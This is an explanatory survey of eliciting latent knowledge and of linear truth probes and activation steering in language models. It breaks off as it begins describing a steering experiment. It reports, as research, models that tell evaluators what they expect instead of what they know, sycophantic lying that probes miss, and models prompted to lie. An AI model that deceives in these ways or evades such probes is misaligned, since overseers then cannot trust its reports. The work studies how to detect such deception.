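# Truth directions and linear probes as evidence about what language models believe

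## Eliciting latent knowledge and how a linear probe works

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It learns many facts in the process, but what it writes does not always agree with them. To find out what a model takes to be true, researchers can study its answers or the numbers it computes to produce them. Since 2023, they have found that true and false statements often separate along a single direction in these numbers, which a very simple classifier can read. They have also found that shifting the numbers along this direction changes the model's answers.

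The result matters to AI safety because of an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment.

### The vault and the reporter

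"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that holds a diamond and is operated by an AI. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to copy their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video scores best. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video.

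The camera image can be misleading. A high-scoring plan might replace the diamond with a fake or, in the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), let a thief tape a photograph of it over the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would work against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

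If a thief is about to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, a predictor that correctly predicts the footage has to represent the tampering in some form, and in this sense it "knows" about it. ARC does not formally define knowledge but lists some signs of a clear case. Among them, the question is about something concrete in the world, the network's computation contains a feature that correlates robustly with the answer, and that correlation is part of why the network predicts well.

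To get at this knowledge, ARC proposes attaching a second output to the predictor, one that shares its internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" This is the reporter. ARC describes two reporters that training might produce:

- The **direct translator** takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and converts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and outputs "in the robber's pack".
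- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and outputs that.

### Why the training data cannot choose between them

Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the natural plan is to train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can confidently say what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers well in these cases will still answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

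Consider one such training case. The label is whatever the human judge says. Since the case is easy, the judge is right, and the label matches the facts. The predictor also has the facts right, so the direct translator's output matches the label. The human simulator outputs what a person would say, which is how the label came about in the first place, so it matches too. The same holds for every case in the set. Both reporters therefore get the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the data contain nothing that favours one over the other. They part ways only where a person would be fooled:

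| Situation | Camera shows | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked image | Diamond | None available | No | Yes |

The judges' mistakes make this problem worse. If a faked image leads a judge to label a case "yes", training penalizes the direct translator for correctly answering "no", but not the human simulator, which reproduces the judge's error.

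ARC considered many fixes. One is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the outcome using their inside knowledge. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates a very careful person who checks for every trick a human could devise. Such a reporter would still miss tricks that no human could devise. Another fix is to penalise complicated reporters, because simulating a whole person ought to take more machinery than looking up a fact. ARC replies that the predictor may represent the world in such foreign terms, such as atoms or fields instead of diamonds, that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. A prize contest drew 197 further proposals, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them.

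*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem. If a training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce a system that imitates its evaluator instead of an honest one. This can happen even if all the feedback in training is correct, provided the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. If the evaluator makes errors in training that a system can learn to predict, a fully capable system is guaranteed to imitate the evaluator. With perfect feedback, the theorem shows only that imitation is possible, not how likely it is. The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it doesn't apply to methods that examine the system's internals, such as probes.

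### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries, computes a result from them, and adds that result back to the stream. After any layer, the residual stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

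Suppose a token's vector has only two entries and starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (2, −1) and the second adds (0, 2), so the token's activations after the second layer are (3, 1). Real models have from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries per token, depending on their size. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers therefore often measure activations at the last token.

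### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind, which computes one weighted sum:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the score up or down. To compute w·x, we multiply the matching entries and add the products. The sigmoid then maps the score, w·x + b, to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. For example, if w = (1, −2), b = 0 and x = (3, 1), as above, the score is 1×3 + (−2)×1 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. If the probe is meant to recognise true statements, 0.73 is its estimate of the probability that this one is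 true. A statement with activations (1, 1) would score −1 and get a probability of about 0.27.

The weights w also define a direction in activation space, and only movement along that direction changes the score. Adding (2, 1) to the activations doesn't change it, because 1×2 + (−2)×1 = 0. When such a direction separates true statements from false ones, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) and related work call it a truth direction.

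Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss over labelled examples. The loss is −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one, so an output of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the statement is true and 1.31 if it is false. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. For longer passages, the score can be averaged over all the tokens, as in the simplest linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

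A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.01 separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

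### A probe as a reporter

A linear probe closely fits the description of a reporter because it produces an answer from a model's internal state, bypassing the model's output. This is attractive because a language model's output is weak evidence of its latent knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. A model might complete "If you break a mirror" with seven years of bad luck, but call the same claim a superstition when asked directly.

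The probe's simplicity does not resolve ARC's worry about the human simulator. A single weighted sum is too crude to work out what a person would conclude from a video, but the model may have already worked that out, and the probe would only need to read the result. Representing what people believe is useful to a network that learns from human writing, since beliefs shape what people write, and a probe could pick up that representation as easily as any other. In their discussion of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, Christiano and colleagues noted that a researcher looking for the neuron that stands for "there is a diamond" might find one that stands for "a human thinks there is a diamond". They thought that checking the neuron's relationships to other neurons might settle such simple cases, but that cases would be harder when a familiar concept is a very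 complicated function of the network's internals. A single weighted sum may not be able to capture such a concept.

High accuracy does not remove the doubt. It shows that one can decode a property from the activations, which is a claim about correlation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress in their survey of the field. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones might be picking up any of at least four properties: whether the statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether people believe it, or whether it is likely as a piece of text. For a capable model they might line up like this:

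| Statement | True | Model believes it | People believe it | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is the capital of Peru" | No | No | No | No |
| "Paris is not the capital of Peru" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" | No | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| "The diamond is on the pedestal", after an unseen theft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
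| "Smith is the mayor", after an election too recent for the model's training text | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In a dataset of plain geography, like the two affirmative statements about Paris, all four properties have the same labels, so training a probe for any of them gives the same probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about a model that answers allies truthfully and rivals falsely. On the ally questions alone, training a probe for "the true answer" is the same calculation as training one for "the answer the model is supposed to give". This is a smaller version of ARC's problem, with a weighted sum in place of the reporter. The problem is worse in ordinary text, where truth correlates with style, topic and how often a claim appears, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out.

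The literature often conflates truth with what the model believes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, describes an ideal truthfulness probe as one that can detect whether the model believes a text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Representation Engineering*, where a truthful model avoids asserting what is false, while an honest model asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats their mistaken offside call is honest but says something false.

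The goal of ELK is to get a model to report what it believes, but the labels in a probe's training set almost always record what is true. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the answer. For such a system, truth is a reasonable proxy for belief, but a probe might still track what people think or what they tend to write. In weaker models, or on questions a model lacks the information to answer, belief and truth can also differ. This leaves open which of these properties a truth direction tracks and how to find out.

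## Training a probe to separate true from false statements

Testing a probe on statements unlike those in its training set is one way to find out what it tracks. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran such a test with 6,084 short statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table, turned one row into a true statement ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran each statement through a language model, recorded the activations at the final word, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict the label. Unlike a linear probe, this network can draw curved boundaries between true and false statements.

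They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best layers, average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2-7b, both models from Meta. Guessing would give 50%, and prompting OPT-6.7b to classify the statements, with a few labelled examples, gave only about 54%. On LLaMA-2-7b the probe reached 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data included less about elements.

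The probe did worse on sentences the model had written. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, and three people checked whether they were true. The probe's accuracy was about 64% at the best layer, and it classified roughly 70% of the sentences as true when only about half were. Using some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

The labels in these experiments record whether a statement is accurate. Despite the paper's title, none of the experiments involved lying, and a model can write a false sentence without intending to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that has already written "Pluto is the smallest", which leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

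### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA-30b. The probes classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy after training on other topics. When they negated some of the facts, producing statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53–60%.

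A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score of 37% suggests that it had learned something that points the wrong way on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest a candidate, which is how closely the things in a statement are associated:

| Statement | True | Closely associated |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes |
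| "Paris is in Japan" | No | No |
| "Paris is not in France" | No | Yes |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | Yes | No |

A probe that reads association gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the original data equally well, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online" and "true and commonly believed". A better dataset can rule out some of these, but they doubt that any dataset can rule out all of them, because a training set can only contain statements that people can label. ARC raised the same difficulty about training a reporter on easy cases.

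### Training on statements and their opposites

In response, Marks and Tegmark built cleaner datasets of simple, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also made versions with "not", and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They took activations from LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, mostly at the full stop ending each statement.

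Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes transfer better. For the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy under every training method tested. Number comparisons and translations share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so the probes can't have relied on either.

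True statements are also usually more likely as text than false ones, so a probe might be detecting likelihood rather than truth. To test this, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes did well on the translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the 70B model, but did worse than chance on some other datasets. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, since "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements must therefore be using something besides likelihood.

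This control rules out one of the four properties that a truth probe might track. The probe could still be tracking common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because people agree about whether each statement in the curated datasets is true.

### A second direction for negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside what the statement is about, its activations are roughly

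τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. Affirmative statements then separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P, so it gives a negated statement the score

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If the two are equally long, the probe's score carries no information about whether a negated statement is true. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

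In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that a truth direction can reverse under negation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Adding the affirmative and negated directions cancels t_P, the component that reverses under negation, and leaves a multiple of t_G, the general truth direction, which scored 0.954 on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues used the same idea to build a classifier that distinguishes true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

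The balance between the two directions changes as a model processes a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured this balance across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounts for the larger share. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements have an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but transfer well by the middle layers. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

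This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30b, which has 60 layers, and t_G should already dominate that late in the model. Their choice of model may matter more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that more capable models have more consistent truth directions, especially under negation, and LLaMA-30b dates from early 2023.

It is also unclear whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several features. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, its author said the experiments could not rule out a mixture, whose features might no longer vary together on new kinds of text.

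### The mass-mean direction

Marks and Tegmark also proposed a simpler way to find a truth direction, which needs no optimisation. Take the average activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false statements, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the mass-mean direction. A small example shows how it can differ from the direction that best separates the two groups. Suppose activations have two entries and follow

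x = t(1, 0) + f(1, 1)

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature, such as the length of the sentence, spread evenly between −3 and 3. Since f averages zero in both groups, μ⁺ = (1, 0) and μ⁻ = (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0), the direction in which the model stores truth.

Logistic regression, described earlier, finds the direction that best separates the groups. Here that direction is (1, −1), because (1, −1)·x = t, so f cancels and every statement gets the right score. The mass-mean direction, (1, 0), classifies only two-thirds of the statements correctly. For example, a true statement with f = −2 has activations (−1, −2), so its score along (1, 0) is −1, which counts as false.

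The mass-mean direction is better for changing what the model represents. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activations changes t from −1 to 1 and leaves f unchanged. Adding (1, −1) also raises t by 2 but lowers f by 1. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean directions usually had more effect on a model's answers than directions from logistic regression.

When the test data resemble the training data, a correction makes the mass-mean probe a better classifier. The corrected probe is

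p = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each group. In the example, adding a little random noise with variance 0.1 to each entry gives Σ the rows (3.1, 3) and (3, 3.1). Then Σ⁻¹θ points along (3.1, −3), which is almost the best separator, while θ itself still points along (1, 0).

The difference of means recovers the truth direction only if f has the same average for true and false statements. Suppose f measures association, and averages 1 for true affirmative statements and −1 for false ones. The difference of means becomes (2, 0) + 2(1, 1) = (4, 2), which mixes truth with association. For negated statements the averages of f are reversed, so adding an equal number of them brings the difference back to (2, 0). This is a simplified explanation of why training on opposites helps.

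### Why a text predictor would track truth

Azaria and Mitchell argue that representing truth helps a model predict text, even though much of that text is false, because whether a statement is true affects what comes next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets.

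*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows one way this could produce a truth direction. Its toy model, a transformer with a single layer, reads sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first pair is correct, the model should put all its probability on the memorised answer for the second. If the first pair is wrong, it should spread its probability over all the attributes. With very many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the average prediction loss by

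H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is a full bit when ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99.

Even with the smaller gain, at ρ = 0.99, a linear probe eventually separated true sequences from false ones. The model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but the probe began to work only after about 7,500, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident after a false pair. This happens because the model averages the vectors for the subject and the attribute. When the two match, parts of them cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales vectors to a standard length, which makes true and false pairs linearly separable and sharpens the prediction after a true pair.

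Real models show some of the same behaviour. Llama-3-8B assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct ending of a factual statement when the statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that did not happen, and an accurate article can mention such events.

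The toy model describes one possible mechanism. In it, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows a subject in the training data. If most of the text repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would put the misconception on the true side. The model therefore explains how a truth-like direction can arise, but it doesn't show that the direction tracks truth rather than what people usually write.

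### Limits found in 2026

Most of the statements so far require a model only to recall a fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* added statements that require some working out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes transferred well between simple facts, their negations and pairs of facts joined by "and", but much less well to statements that need several steps:

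| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one operation | Simple, negated and joined facts | 0.96 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic with two operations | Arithmetic with three operations | Below 0.65 |

Some of these failures may come from the model rather than the probe. The study did not check whether the model could answer the harder questions, and if it hasn't computed a sum by the end of the statement, its activations won't represent whether the statement is true. This can't fully explain the failures on city counts, because a probe trained directly on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the probe trained on two-city lists missed. The study covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do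 better.

The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Adding such a question also improved transfer for some probes. Those trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without it, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

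In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They used statements true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and judgements about whether an action is wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others.

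The same probes almost completely failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC near 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, first without added context and then with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They compared these lies with cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

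This result could mean that the probe misses a real lie, or that the expert persuaded the model. If the model was persuaded, the new answer is what it now believes, and a good belief probe should score near 0.5. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they limited the data to questions the model had first answered confidently, or to questions it had first answered correctly. This makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a confident person can also defer to an expert.

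Training one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together restored high performance on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find it. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already found, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), that training on more than 40 varied datasets improves transfer. For ELK, though, joint training helps only where someone can supply labelled examples of each kind of lie. High performance after joint training doesn't show that the probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

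Part of the gap between sycophancy and the other kinds comes from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lying. In the 70B model, the AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it. So post-training, which can encourage sycophantic lying, may also make truth probes less reliable at detecting it.

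The most general direction also worked poorly for changing answers. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along different truth directions and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of narrower ones, and that the model uses those narrower directions when it answers.

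## Changing a model's answers by shifting its activations

A probe can pick up information that a model computes but never uses. Zou and colleagues found an example in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Logistic regression found the direction that best picked out the more desirable of two scenarios, but strengthening or suppressing that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. A probe's accuracy on new statements is therefore evidence of correlation only. To learn whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers shift its activations along that direction while it runs, which is called steering, and see whether its answers change.

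Steering experiments need a control, because a large enough shift in any direction can change a model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to fit a direction for correct answers, then steered Qwen2-7B, a small open model, along that direction on 617 other questions. Going from the strongest negative shift to the strongest positive one changed the score by 9.1 percentage points. The same shifts along a random direction or a direction perpendicular to the fitted one changed it by less than a point.

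### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used steering to make models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as one about what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. The benchmark lists several true and false answers to each question, which gave the study 5,918 question-answer pairs.

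Li and colleagues worked on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They ran every question-answer pair through the model, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained one linear probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, many probes did no better than chance, while the best, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy.

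They then kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and left the others alone. For each chosen head they computed the mass-mean direction θ, scaled to length 1, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it. While the model writes, the intervention shifts each chosen head by α standard deviations, so that a layer's attention step becomes

x_new = x + Σ Q(a + ασθ)

Here x is the residual stream, a is a head's usual output, Q is the matrix that converts this output into a vector the size of the residual stream, and the sum runs over the heads in the layer. Li and colleagues chose an α of 15, so if σ is 0.2, the head's output moves by 3 along θ. The shift is the same for every question and every token the model generates.

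A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain was smaller on LLaMA-7B itself, where Li and colleagues compared several methods that each used 5% of the questions:

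| Method on LLaMA-7B | True × informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Few-shot prompting, which only puts example questions and answers before the new question, did better than the intervention. The intervention also reduced the share of informative answers from about 97% to 89%, calculated by dividing the first column by the second.

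The choice of direction mattered. In a separate comparison using more of the questions, the score was 42.3% with the mass-mean direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights and 31.2% with a random direction. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

A higher TruthfulQA score after such a shift could still be partly an effect of style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as length, hedging and negations, picks out the true ones 68.9% of the time without access to the question. A mass-mean direction fitted to these answers will include some of that stylistic difference, and a shift along it could make the model more cautious and more likely to say "No", which helps on questions designed as traps.

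*Inference-Time Intervention* also scores LLaMA-7B by whether it gives the true answer a higher probability than the listed false ones. On this measure, the intervention used in the table above raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The model's written answers changed far more than its ranking of answers did, which fits the explanation from style. But style alone would not obviously explain why directions fitted to TruthfulQA also raised accuracy a little on other benchmarks, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on a set of trivia questions.

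Steering's practical advantage over prompting has not lasted on stronger models. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) trained steering vectors that raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Prompting worked much better on the next versions, and steering no longer beat it.

### The gap between knowing and telling

Li and colleagues motivate their method with a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers. They take this gap as a sign that the model has information its output doesn't show.

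The two figures come from different tasks. The probe classifies a finished answer as true or false, so random guessing scores 50%. Choosing "false" every time would score about 56%, because TruthfulQA lists more false answers than true ones. The model has to write its own answer, so its score has no comparable baseline, and recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. The probe's figure is also somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 1,024 heads, chosen using the same held-out answers on which it was scored.

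In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test that gave both sides the same task. They had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, and added the correct answer where it was missing. They scored every answer with several methods and evaluated each method by K, essentially the AUROC among the answers to a single question.

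In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by the probability that the model would generate them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct did so in five, and ranking them by a linear probe's score did so in all eight.

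The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score across all the questions. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

So a gap between the probe and the model's outputs remains on equal terms, but its size depends on the model and on how one asks. Asking a model to check an answer always revealed more than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, which accounts for Llama's small gap. The probe also had an advantage over the outputs because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions about the same four subjects (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors).

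### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues also compared what a model writes with what a direction in its activations indicates, but they found the direction without labels. They placed questions with possible answers in a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following" and ends just before the model would state the amount. They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted them in pairs. The reading vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. If the differences were (3, 1), (−3, −1) and (6, 2), it would point along (3, 1). The researchers used a few labelled examples to determine which end of the vector means "true" and which layer to use.

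They tested reading vectors on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, taking the answer that scored highest along the vector. They compared this with the standard scoring, which takes the answer whose text the model finds most probable, and with asking the model to rate how truthful each answer is on a seven-step verbal scale. The reading vectors came from three small sets of examples, which explains the ranges:

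| LLaMA-2 chat model | Standard scoring | Model rates each answer | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are low largely because the model is dishonest, meaning that it knowingly gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth.

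The middle column counts against this. Asking the 70B model to rate answers closes 29 points of the 40-point gap between standard scoring and the best reading vector. A dishonest model would have no reason to answer falsely under one method and then rate the same answers truthfully under the other. A simpler explanation is that standard scoring measures how probable each answer is as text, rather than whether the model judges it true, and popular misconceptions are probable text. This would also explain why the 70B model scores no better than the 7B model under standard scoring. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), from the team that built the benchmark, attributes a similar pattern in early large models to their greater ability to model the errors in their training text.

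The remaining 11 points, and the much larger gap in the 7B model, do suggest that the models contain information their ratings don't reflect. But a small model may lack the skill to use a seven-step scale well, which would not make its ratings lies.

For steering, Zou and colleagues built a different vector. They gave a model true statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and extracted the direction that separates the two conditions. This direction distinguished the conditions in new examples more than 90% of the time. Adding it to the activations of a model that had been prompted to lie made the model name Mount Everest as the highest mountain. Subtracting it made a model that had been answering truthfully answer that the highest mountain was in the United States.

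On TruthfulQA, they used a similar pair of instructions, one asking for a truthful answer and the other for an untruthful one, and computed the vector from unrelated tasks. Adding it raised the 13B model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant that needs more compute reached 54.0%. It runs each question under both instructions and adds the resulting difference in activations.

Because these vectors come from instructions, they may represent the role the model has been told to play. A model can switch from playing a liar to playing an honest speaker without changing what it believes, so a vector that causes the switch need not represent whether the model believes any particular statement. Zou and colleagues report that a written request to be truthful did not raise the standard score, so the vector has a larger effect than the request, but it could have that effect by strengthening the same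 role.

### Making a model treat a false statement as true

Marks and Tegmark tried to change how the model labels single statements, without using instructions. Their prompt contains two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for the model to label.

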